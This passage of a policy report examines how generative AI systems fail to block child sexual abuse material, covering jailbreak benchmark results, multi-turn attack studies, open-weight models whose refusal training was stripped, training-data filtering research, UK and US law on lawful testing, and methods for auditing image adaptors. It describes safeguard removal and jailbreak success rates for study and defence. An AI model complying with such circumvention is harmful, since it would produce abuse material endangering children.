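Any of these rows is compatible with the published result. Even the 21% is uncertain, because the grader's measured error rates are averages over all the hazards and may be wrong for child exploitation. The error rates must also differ between models. Three models were graded "Very Good" on ordinary prompts. Under attack, one of them dropped to "Fair" and none stayed above "Good", so the other two must have been graded "Good", with reported failure rates of at most 23.1%. Rates that low would be very unlikely if the grader had wrongly flagged 29.7% of their harmless responses.

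The evidence that jailbreaks raise the failure rate is much stronger than the evidence for how much they raise it. OpenAI's manual review found real jailbreak failures in every model it examined, and Wei and colleagues' explanation gives good reason to expect them. But AILuminate doesn't establish that jailbreaks nearly double the failure rate for child exploitation, or that open-weight models fail on 23% of plain requests about it. People could settle much of this by grading a few hundred child-exploitation responses from each half of the test, if the law let them handle the material.

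### Known attacks on unnamed models

Goel and colleagues used only attacks that were already public, so a good score is little evidence that a system would resist a new attack. MLCommons keeps the list of attacks secret and tells the owners of the tested systems about them privately. This avoids giving offenders a list of attacks that work, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks resemble those that offenders use. A developer could also train a model against the disclosed attacks and raise its next score without making it more resistant to jailbreaks in general.

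The ordinary prompts have a similar weakness. They come from the public practice set, so some developers may have trained on them. Such training would lower a model's failure rate on the ordinary prompts, probably more than on the altered ones, which would widen its resilience gap.

MLCommons' policy for drafts is to test only open-weight models and not name them. Goel and colleagues drew the models from a popular ranking in August 2025, favouring those that were easy to run, and skipped any that didn't work at the first attempt. The average therefore isn't representative of open-weight models at the time, let alone of ChatGPT, Claude or Grok as their companies run them. It also doesn't show whether most models failed on about 23% of child-exploitation prompts or half failed on almost none and half on nearly 45%. The attacks didn't change the models' weights, so the results don't cover safeguard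 removal.

The benchmark's image version tests five models with two jailbreak tactics. Jailbreaking lowered the average share of safe responses by 25.27 percentage points, but child exploitation isn't one of the version's five hazard categories. The models take images as input and answer in text, so this version wouldn't have detected Grok's image-editing failure either.

Both versions are limited to English and to single exchanges. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks spread over a conversation can succeed much more often than single prompts. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 proprietary models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations, and the rate against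 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Anthropic's models did best on single prompts, and attacks on them succeeded between 11% and 16% of the time in conversations.

Amazon's three Nova models instead had lower rates in conversations than on single prompts. One of them had the lowest conversation rate of any model, at about 8%, despite a fairly high rate on single prompts. A single-prompt test can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as understate the risk. Turning on reasoning also made a difference, roughly halving the conversation rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88%. These figures cover harmful requests in general. Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, but the Nova results don't serve that interest.

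MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* promised version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate grader, more languages and public results for named models. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead published a method for classifying single-prompt attacks, which it says is not a benchmark release. The method puts each attack in exactly one category based on how it works, so that a future test can cover the categories evenly. It also calls for measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each family of attacks, since an average can hide attacks that the grader judges poorly. Both changes would address weaknesses in v0.5. In June, MLCommons still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a v0.5 draft, and no version 1.0 seems to have followed.

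*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is in some ways a more useful measure than a failure rate, because it accounts for an attacker who keeps trying and chooses the best method. But FAR.AI tested requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and developers may have stronger or weaker safeguards for those subjects than for child safety.

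In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new test of refusals under common attacks. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. AILuminate measures only how well they refuse harmful requests, so its grades don't reflect over-refusal.

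## Open-weight models whose safety training was removed

MLCommons' jailbreaks altered only the prompts, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter the model itself. In May 2026, the Financial Times (FT) and Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers, reported that altered versions of models from Meta and Google answered requests about child exploitation.

### The tests and the companies' replies

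The Irish Times also published the FT's findings in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The testers used copies of models whose weights someone had altered to stop them refusing requests. An altered Google Gemma model wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, which are CSAM under this report's definition. The FT's reporters altered a Meta Llama model themselves in less than ten minutes, and it then answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss.

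The article gives examples but no failure rates. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026) describes a separate test in which Alice measured those rates. The test used 110 harmful prompts in six categories: child exploitation, biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, phishing and violent extremism. Orr tested five safety-trained models before and after alteration, and used a sixth model that already lacked safeguards as a control.

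The five original models complied with about 32 of 550 prompts (5.8%), and the altered copies complied with 539 (98.0%). According to Alice, one of the five refused all 110 prompts before it was altered and complied with all 110 afterward, which would include every child-exploitation prompt in the set.

Orr's headline results don't include a separate rate for child exploitation, but the totals limit what it could be. If the six categories were about the same size, roughly 92 of the 550 trials concerned child exploitation. The altered copies failed to comply in only 11 trials across all categories, so they complied in at least about 88% of the child-exploitation trials. By the same reasoning, the originals complied in at most 35% of them. If the set had only ten child-exploitation prompts, the lower limit for the altered copies would be 78%.

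Grader errors, which distort low rates most, probably don't explain much of a change this large. A more important limitation of compliance rates is that a model can comply and still give a wrong or useless answer. Someone who asks for help with a chemical weapon needs a correct answer, but a sexual story about a child is prohibited content even if it is badly written. For written CSAM, the compliance rate is therefore close to a direct measure of the harm.

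Alice has a commercial interest in making the danger look serious, and the exact rates depend on its own prompts and grading. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, supports the general finding. It also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

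Google didn't dispute the finding either. It called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk, unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value. Alice gave its findings to the FT without first telling any of the three companies.

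As The Irish Times reports them, none of these replies specifically addresses child exploitation. If Google's tests measure how often the original model refuses, they reveal little about an altered copy. Meta's threshold seems unlikely to stop a model because of CSAM, since "catastrophic" usually refers to dangers such as weapons that could kill many people.

Altered models are easy to find. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, counts more than 6,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The creator of one removal tool told the FT that models made with it had 13 million downloads. Neither figure shows how many people use altered models to make CSAM, because one person may download many copies, many users have other purposes, and the models run on private computers where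 nobody records the requests.

### Why the change can be nearly total

A language model gets its knowledge and writing skill from its main training run, and later safety training mostly changes how it tends to use them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that such late training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Someone who removes the tendency to refuse doesn't have to teach the model anything, because it could already write the prohibited answer.

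The tendency to refuse also seems to be largely shared between subjects. Orr's altered models complied almost every time across six different kinds of harm, which would be surprising if each kind of refusal had to be removed separately. Someone who alters a model because it refuses questions about computer security may therefore also unintentionally remove its refusals of requests for child sexual abuse material.

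Removing a model's safeguards permanently eliminates its tendency to refuse, which a jailbreak has to overcome on every request. This plausibly explains why Orr's altered models complied 98% of the time, while the models in MLCommons' benchmark failed on an average of 41% of child-exploitation prompts under jailbreak. But the two tests used different prompts, models and graders, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure how much more effective removal is.

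The developer's other protections disappear too. In the earlier example of a hosted model with an imperfect filter, 0.1% of prohibited requests got through. With no filter and a copy that complies as often as Orr's did, 98% would get through, nearly a thousand times as many. Even if the company cut the original model's own failure rate to a tenth, the rate for altered copies might not change. The creator of the removal tool claimed to have removed the safety training from a newer Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

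Bengio and colleagues point out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the copies, and users may not install a corrected version. Offenders have good reason to keep using the uncorrected one. Hosting sites can delete altered copies, which stops many casual users, but determined people can keep their own copies or upload them elsewhere.

The refusal failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a downloaded model, because the user can choose whether it refuses. What the model can produce matters more, and that depends mainly on the data used in the main training run, which the developer controls only before release.

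### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove CSAM from the training data and try to stop a model from learning the separate ideas it might combine into CSAM.

In April 2024, nine companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to a set of child-safety principles (Thorn, 2024). Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a promise to detect and remove CSAM from its training data and to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content. The separation promise covers image, video and audio models but doesn't mention text models, which wrote the answers in Alice's tests. Separation would be much harder for text, since ordinary novels, news reports and medical books discuss both children and sex.

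Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested one way to keep children and sexual material separate in training data, which is to remove every picture of a child. They chose to remove children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". The alternative is to remove the sexual material. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 tried this by leaving out images that a classifier scored as highly sexual, but researchers later found that the models could still produce sexually explicit pictures.

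Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in pictures. The best method detected 94% of the pictures that showed a child, so it would miss 6 million in a data set with 100 million such pictures.

They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public data sets. To avoid making anything illegal, they asked the models for a child wearing glasses, which also requires a model to combine two ideas. They measured protection by the time an adversary would need:

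time needed = t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time taken to adapt the model, t₂ is the time taken to make and check one image, and Q is the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen probability of success. Users of a closed model usually can't adapt it, so t₁ is zero and the filter has to make Q very large to be protective. For an open-weight model, a filter is protective only if adapting the model takes about as much effort as training a new one.

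The filters fell far short of both goals. An adversary who could only write prompts needed at most 12 attempts to get an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability. If "high" means 95%, about one attempt in five succeeded. The children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models, but most still looked under 18. When the researchers trained the filtered models further, the number of attempts fell to roughly that for the unfiltered models, and the difference in apparent age shrank to about three years.

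A perfect filter might not have helped much either. Creţu and colleagues prompted an existing image model for a cartoon character invented after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children out of training data offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

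"None" may be slightly too strong, because someone who downloads a filtered model and doesn't adapt it faces the same small obstacle as the user of a closed one. CSAM may also be harder for a model to compose than a clothed child in glasses, as the researchers acknowledge, and they used much smaller data sets than commercial developers do. A real filter could therefore raise Q by more than theirs did. But the conclusion about open weights depends mainly on how easily people can restore a missing concept, and offenders already train models on CSAM, as Kale and colleagues describe. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

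Filtering also makes models less useful for legitimate purposes. One of the filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and models from both data sets drew older women when asked for a mother. An earlier model trained without any pictures of people couldn't draw people at all. That would prevent users from producing CSAM by prompting alone, but it would make the model useless for many ordinary purposes.

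Filtering seems more worthwhile for a hosted service, where each extra attempt gives the company another chance to block the request or close the account. On a home computer, the user loses very little by trying again.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

The strongest evidence that the effects of filtering training data can survive later changes to a model comes from research on biological threats. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a text model could be kept from learning about these threats. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about dangerous biology.

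The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

The researchers measured knowledge with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that was hardest to answer by guessing. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

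O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about it. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after the main training run. Further training on harmless text quickly undid those later methods but did not teach the filtered models the subject. Unlike models trained to refuse, the filtered models had little knowledge of the subject to recover.

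A filtered model could still answer questions about dangerous biology if the user supplied a text containing the answer. Adding one of the later methods helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers also concede that 300 million tokens isn't very many. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle, since the harmless research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to build.

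O'Brien and colleagues studied only biology, and only in models that process text, so any lesson for CSAM is an inference. The inference looks weak because a biological weapon requires precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a sexual story about a child requires hardly any specialised knowledge. A model could write one from what it knows about children, sex and storytelling, and no developer could remove all of that from a general chatbot.

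O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Other researchers had found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suppresses knowledge but not propensities, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. This is a hypothesis, but Bengio and colleagues likewise report in their 2025 update that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

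The other reason is that attackers can get the material they need more easily. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons may struggle to find good text on the subject. Offenders often already have CSAM, and Creţu and colleagues' results suggest they may not need it to adapt an image model.

Filtering might work better against detailed advice on grooming or avoiding detection, which depends partly on specialised knowledge. But much of that knowledge also appears in guides for parents and teachers. A model that had never read about grooming might fail to recognise it when a child described it. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, raised a more general form of this objection, telling the FT that removing dangerous material could leave models "naive" and unable to tell when someone was using them maliciously.

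### Who is responsible for an altered model?

A person who uses an altered model to make CSAM is responsible for doing so, but people disagree about how much responsibility falls on those who made it easy. Bengio and colleagues say in their 2026 report that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

The removal tool's creator told NPR that AI models are tools and that criminals will use tools. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Models that don't refuse also have lawful uses. WYSU mentions cybersecurity research, catching criminals, and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

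These are reasonable arguments for letting adults ask an AI about controversial or dangerous subjects, but they are much weaker as a defence of a model that will sexualise children. Neither free inquiry nor a fair distribution of power requires such a model. Common removal methods take away nearly all refusals together, so a person who distributes an altered model supplies one that will both answer those questions and sexualise children. A developer could reduce the demand for altered models by refusing fewer legitimate requests, but this would not deter people who want CSAM.

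Google describes the removal of safety training as a known problem. This weakens an argument developers can make, that they trained the model to refuse and somebody else undid their work. The principles that Google and Meta signed commit them to releasing models only after evaluating them for child safety. A company could satisfy the wording by testing only the original model, even though it knows that altered copies will follow. Bengio and colleagues argue that open-weight models need additional testing before release for this reason.

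Hosting sites have more power over altered copies of a model than its original developers do, because the sites can delete the copies or refuse to list them. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) names Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, as co-authors, but some of its commitments don't fit them. According to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, when Thorn checked on the pledge about training data, Civitai answered that it doesn't develop models and so has no data to clean. Thorn found no gap between what Civitai had promised and what it had done. A hosting site can therefore keep its promises while models trained on uncleaned data remain available on it.

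Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. The company took down one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. He questions whether Hugging Face is following its own content policy, and thinks the matter is more pressing since Nvidia bought the company. The labels are easy to search for, so a site could at least review the models that carry them. Uploaders might respond by dropping the labels, and the site would then have to test the models, using methods that don't generate any images when testing image generators.

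A ban on open weights would prevent the problem for new models but would also remove the benefits that Bengio and colleagues list: people who could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language or a medical task, outside researchers can look for flaws, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Some of these benefits matter for child protection. An organisation that handles abuse reports may not want to send a victim's words to an outside company, and MLCommons tested only open-weight models in its draft jailbreak benchmark. A ban in one country would also leave models from elsewhere available. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes China as having embraced open weights.

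A developer deciding whether to release a model could instead ask how much it would add to the risk from models already available, which Bengio and colleagues call its marginal risk. For written CSAM, one more text model may add little, since altered models can already produce it. An image or video generator that is more realistic, or better at copying a real child's likeness, could add much more. But this test becomes more permissive with every release, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one, even if each seemed acceptable at the time.

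## Testing for illegal content within the law

A developer can't simply measure how much a new image generator would add to the supply of child sexual abuse material by asking the model for some and counting the results. Unlike in most safety tests, each failure may be a crime, because the tester has made an illegal image and possesses it.

Testing a model may be unlawful even if it refuses every request. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, note that several jurisdictions, including the United States, prohibit attempts to generate CSAM, regardless of the tester's intent or whether the attempt succeeds. If so, a company can't protect itself legally by deleting any images promptly or by being confident that its model will refuse.

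These limits help explain why the published failure rates for child safety cover written answers and not images of children.

### Why there is no standard test set

*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues) attributes the lack of standard evaluation data to restrictions on who can hold it. Prompts are the easiest part of that data to assemble. MLCommons wrote child-exploitation prompts for AILuminate, the closest thing to a standard test, but AILuminate covers only text responses.

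Grading the responses is harder, because an accurate classifier must be trained on real examples and most organisations can't lawfully keep any. Developers therefore can't compare their image filters' miss rates on a shared collection of illegal pictures. Reviewers could correct a classifier's mistakes, as OpenAI's staff did when they reread jailbreak results. But looking at abuse material can cause lasting trauma, so even an organisation with legal permission has good reason to minimise human review.

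A shared test would probably have to stay private, like the half of AILuminate's prompts that MLCommons hides from developers. Kale and colleagues warn that fixed benchmarks soon become outdated as offenders change their methods, so a trusted organisation would need to run the test and replace its prompts regularly.

### The UK's power to authorise testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed a defence for people who test AI models for illegal content. Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether an AI can produce CSAM. This meant they couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

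The proposal became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The purpose of the testing must be to investigate either whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material or whether the technology could be used that way. An authorised tester could therefore examine both a model that an offender had trained on CSAM and an ordinary commercial model before its release.

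An earlier version of the bill covered only tools for generating child abuse images. The government widened it to include other harms, such as advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Section 112 lists the offences the defence could cover. People can commit some of them with text alone, such as publishing an obscene article, sending indecent messages over a public network, and possessing a manual on how to abuse children. A developer that saves a chatbot's detailed answer about grooming might conceivably possess such a manual, so text tests also carry some legal risk.

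The Act doesn't restrict authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that ministers could authorise civil servants. Parliament would have to approve the regulations in draft but would not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office regards these as essentially contractual or regulatory decisions and wants to be able to change them quickly as the technology changes.

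The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees to cover the government's costs, and let ministers suspend or withdraw permission. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. A minister promised the House of Lords that the conditions would be "rigorous", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Act leaves it to the regulations and ministers to decide how testers must store the images, who may see them, and when testers must destroy them.

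Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the testing defence. As of December 2026, ministers don't appear to have used that power. Until they do, a developer who generates an illegal image during a test in Britain can't rely on the defence, whatever the purpose of the test.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that this will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse. The offence could still affect people who study the altered models, because they would have to possess them. The Act has defences for the intelligence agencies, for Ofcom and for work to prevent or investigate crime, and the testing defence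 could protect other researchers. The offence had not taken effect by August. Further parts of the Act took effect on 6 November, but the only ones that PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes are new pornography offences.

Critics complain that nobody has to use the defence. One speaker in Parliament called it "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, and backed an amendment that would have required companies to assess the risk and reduce it within 14 days. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, also wanted mandatory testing. They have a point, because the companies most worried about what a test would find have the least reason to volunteer. But the government can hardly require a test that is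 still a crime, so it would have to create the defence first.

The defence would also apply only to offences under UK law. Most of the developers in the preceding sections are American, and a company that ran the same test in California would still have to comply with US law. It could ask an authorised British organisation to do the testing instead, but if the model ran on American servers, the company would need legal advice on whether it had produced the images in the United States.

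### The case for a safe harbour in the United States

In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, Riana Pfefferkorn, a former technology lawyer and now a policy fellow at Stanford, argued for a change in US law in a New York Times essay (also published by CNA as *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*). She explains that producing or possessing CSAM is a serious crime, with no exception for research or testing. A company therefore risks prosecution if it attacks its own model as hard as an offender would, but if it avoids such tests, it may release a model with weaknesses that offenders will find first.

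Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they test responsibly. She and her colleagues found that legal risk discourages companies from doing all they can to protect their models. She doesn't cite a case in which prosecutors charged a good-faith tester, so the chance of prosecution may be low. But even a small chance of prison could deter an employee, and a company's lawyers have little to gain by approving the test.

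She acknowledges several objections. Careless testers might leak the images they make. Offenders might claim they were only testing. Some politicians don't want voters to see them giving large technology companies more legal immunity.

Pfefferkorn replies with an example from computer security. Researchers who looked for flaws in other people's software feared for years that prosecutors would treat them as hackers. Congress never passed a safe harbour for them, partly because of similar worries about careless and malicious people. In 2022, after damaging Russian cyberattacks, the Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. Pfefferkorn concludes that the law had scared off people trying to help without stopping the criminals.

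The comparison supports her claim about deterrence, but it is weaker on the danger of leaks. Once a company fixes a flaw that a security researcher has reported, the report is much less useful to criminals. But an abuse image is still harmful after the developer fixes the model, particularly if it resembles a real child. A safe harbour for CSAM testing would therefore need strict rules on storage and deletion, and probably a limit on how many images a tester could make.

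The risk of people falsely claiming to be testers depends on when testers have to seek approval. Arkansas recently passed a law against AI-generated CSAM that exempts good-faith adversarial testing. If testers don't have to register beforehand, a court may have to decide afterwards whether someone found with illegal images was really testing a model. In Britain, the government approves each tester in advance, which makes that excuse much harder to use. Advance approval is also slower, and it may exclude independent researchers who can't afford the fees or whose findings would embarrass the government. For images, I think it is worth these drawbacks, because few people need to run such tests and the harm from a leak could be permanent.

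An Arkansas exemption can't protect a tester from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn also describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would limit developers' liability if they followed best practices when screening training data for CSAM. The bill would help them clean their data, but it wouldn't let them test what the finished model can produce. She says Britain had already enacted a testing law, but Parliament was still debating it when she wrote.

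Federal law doesn't seem to have changed in the months after her essay. In July, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a WebWire announcement of research at MIT, still described generating CSAM as illegal in the United States regardless of intent.

### Auditing a model without generating anything

The research in that announcement avoids the legal problem by examining a model's internal activity instead of its output. Suriyakumar and colleagues, at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, studied LoRA adaptors, which are small files that specialise an image model in a subject or style. An offender can train an adaptor on CSAM and share it much more easily than a whole model. The researchers wanted hosting sites to be able to detect these adaptors before anyone downloaded them.

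Their method, Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. The auditor attaches an adaptor to the image model it was made for and feeds in random noise, with no written prompt.
2. The model starts to process the noise, as it would when making a picture. The auditor records the activity in one or more of its internal layers at each stage, but never converts the result into an image.
3. The auditor repeats this with many samples of noise and averages the recordings to get a numerical summary of how the adaptor changes the model's behaviour.
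4. A classifier compares the summary with those of adaptors whose training material is already known, and predicts whether someone trained the new one on CSAM.

In its simplest form, the summary is an average over m noise samples and T stages:

summary = (1/mT) × Σⱼ Σₜ H(j, t)

Here H(j, t) is the model's recorded internal activity for noise sample j at stage t. Small changes to a model's weights cause roughly proportional changes in this activity. Adaptors trained on similar material should therefore change it in similar ways, which the classifier is designed to detect.

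The researchers first tested the idea on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varied the training settings, and used 1,024 noise samples for each adaptor. They also tested the classifier on data sets it hadn't seen during training. A simpler method that looked only at the adaptors' weights did better on some image models, but they found that it was partly recognising which data set an adaptor came from, so it might fail on an offender's private collection. They then tested adaptors from public sites and CSAM adaptors accessed through organisations authorised to hold them.

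According to WebWire, the method identified adaptors specialised for CSAM with 100% accuracy. How much this proves depends on the number of adaptors tested. If the method caught all 50 of 50, for example, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar ones, by the rule of three.

A hosting site would also need a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose users upload 100,000 harmless adaptors and 100 made for CSAM. A method that caught all 100 but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones would produce 1,100 alerts, and only one in eleven would be correct. The site couldn't lawfully check an alert by generating a picture, so it would have to either rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's description, or remove many harmless files.

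British law may discourage sites from auditing the models that users upload. Once the image-generator offence is in force, it will exempt a service that unknowingly stores an illegal model for a user, provided that the service removes it promptly on finding out. A site that audits its uploads will find more illegal models and have to remove each one. Requiring large hosting sites to run audits would remove their incentive to avoid checking.

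According to the paper, the method detects whether someone trained an adaptor directly on CSAM. This is a narrower claim than in the MIT announcement, which describes the method as a way to determine whether a model can produce CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude cases where a user merges models or combines several adaptors. An ordinary model that can combine separately learned ideas could also pass this audit and still produce CSAM.

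The audit can't measure a refusal failure rate either, because it involves no requests. A hosted model might be capable of producing CSAM but refuse every time, while a model with no safety training might never refuse but be unable to draw a recognisable person. Gaussian probing applies only to image generators, so it couldn't be used to check a chatbot such as Claude, and outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights are secret. Its results are most relevant to downloaded models, where capability matters more than refusal.

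*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes a method that takes less computation because it examines an adaptor's weights without running the model. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise age from adaptors made with harmless pictures of faces, then tested it on adaptors unrelated to age. They wanted it to give no confident answer on these, since most uploads to a real site would be unrelated too. The test needs no illegal material, so other researchers can repeat it. But a site would need to detect both whether an adaptor concerns children and whether it sexualises them, which are separate tasks.

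### Substitutes, and what each adds to the uncertainty

Developers who can't test for illegal images directly can test for a similar but lawful substitute. The result is evidence about CSAM only to the extent that the substitute resembles it.

The most common substitute is a text-only test. It measures refusals well for a product that only writes text, but it can be badly misleading for one that also makes images, as it was for Grok.

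If a chatbot passes image requests to a separate generator, its developer could learn more without producing any images by disconnecting the generator and counting how often the chatbot tries to send it a prohibited request. If the chatbot does so for 3% of requests, at most 3% could lead to an illegal image by that route, and the generator's own protections should reduce the figure further. The test doesn't cover users who can reach the generator directly, and the company would still need legal advice, since prosecutors might regard some of the requests as attempted crimes.

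Changing an image's style doesn't avoid the law, at least in Britain. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that a realistic AI image can count as a "pseudo-photograph" of a child, while an obvious cartoon may be illegal under a separate law on prohibited images. Lawyers are unsure which offence applies to some images in between, but a tester can't assume they are lawful.

Developers can also test the component concepts separately, by asking for harmless pictures of children in one test and sexual pictures of adults in another. If a model can't produce one of the components, it probably can't combine them, though further training might supply what is missing. If it can produce both, the developer learns that the danger is real but not how often the model would refuse a request that combines them. That rate can't be calculated from the component rates, because two services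 could each comply with 95% of requests for either component alone, yet one might refuse every combined request while the other refuses none.

Testers can instead choose a harmless combination, as Creţu and colleagues did with a child wearing glasses. This tests capability, but the result may be an overestimate if the illegal combination is harder to draw. It can't measure refusal, because a model has no reason to refuse to draw a child in glasses.

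Requests for sexualised pictures of consenting adults are a closer substitute for testing refusals, if the developer's policy prohibits those pictures too. The failure rate on these requests will overstate the rate for child sexual abuse material if the developer has added stronger protections for children. It may understate that rate if a filter mistakes teenagers for adults, which a test using only adults can't detect.

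Running more trials of a substitute test reduces the statistical error, but not the error that comes from testing substitute requests instead of real ones. Suppose a developer finds 100 failures in 10,000 substitute trials, a rate of 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the failure rate for real CSAM requests could be anywhere from a fifth of the substitute rate to five times that rate, the plausible range is about 0.2% to 5%, and another 100,000 trials would hardly narrow it. A developer that published "1%, plus or minus 0.2 points" as its CSAM failure rate would be leaving out most of the uncertainty.

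A few lawful tests on real requests could reduce that uncertainty much more. If an authorised tester sent 1,000 such requests to the same model and found ten failures, the 95% range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%, and nobody would have to guess how well the substitute matched real requests. The tester could also compare results from real and substitute requests across several models to see which substitutes best predict real failures. Developers could then use those substitutes for routine testing. This seems the most valuable use of the British power, because it would improve many tests while requiring few illegal images.

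## How developers should report the remaining risk

After testing a system, a developer has to decide how much to publish. Outsiders have only the developer's disclosures and publicly known failures from which to judge the risk that remains with every safeguard in place.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Some developers publish a failure rate, some say only that a model met a threshold, some describe their precautions in general terms, and some publish nothing.

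A rate is the most useful of these, particularly if the developer also gives the number of trials. OpenAI gave both for Images 2.0, so readers could calculate error margins and check whether the filters missed the same images. Anthropic publishes child-safety rates with error margins but no sample sizes. xAI reports a rate of 0.00% with neither an error margin nor a sample size.

A threshold statement shows whether a model passed but not by how much. If the limit is 1%, a model that fails on 0.9% of requests and one that fails on 0.01% both pass, though the first fails 90 times as often. The statement is more useful if the developer published the limit before testing and required the upper bound on the failure rate, not just the observed rate, to fall below it. By that standard, 300 trials without a failure wouldn't be enough to meet a limit of 0.1%.

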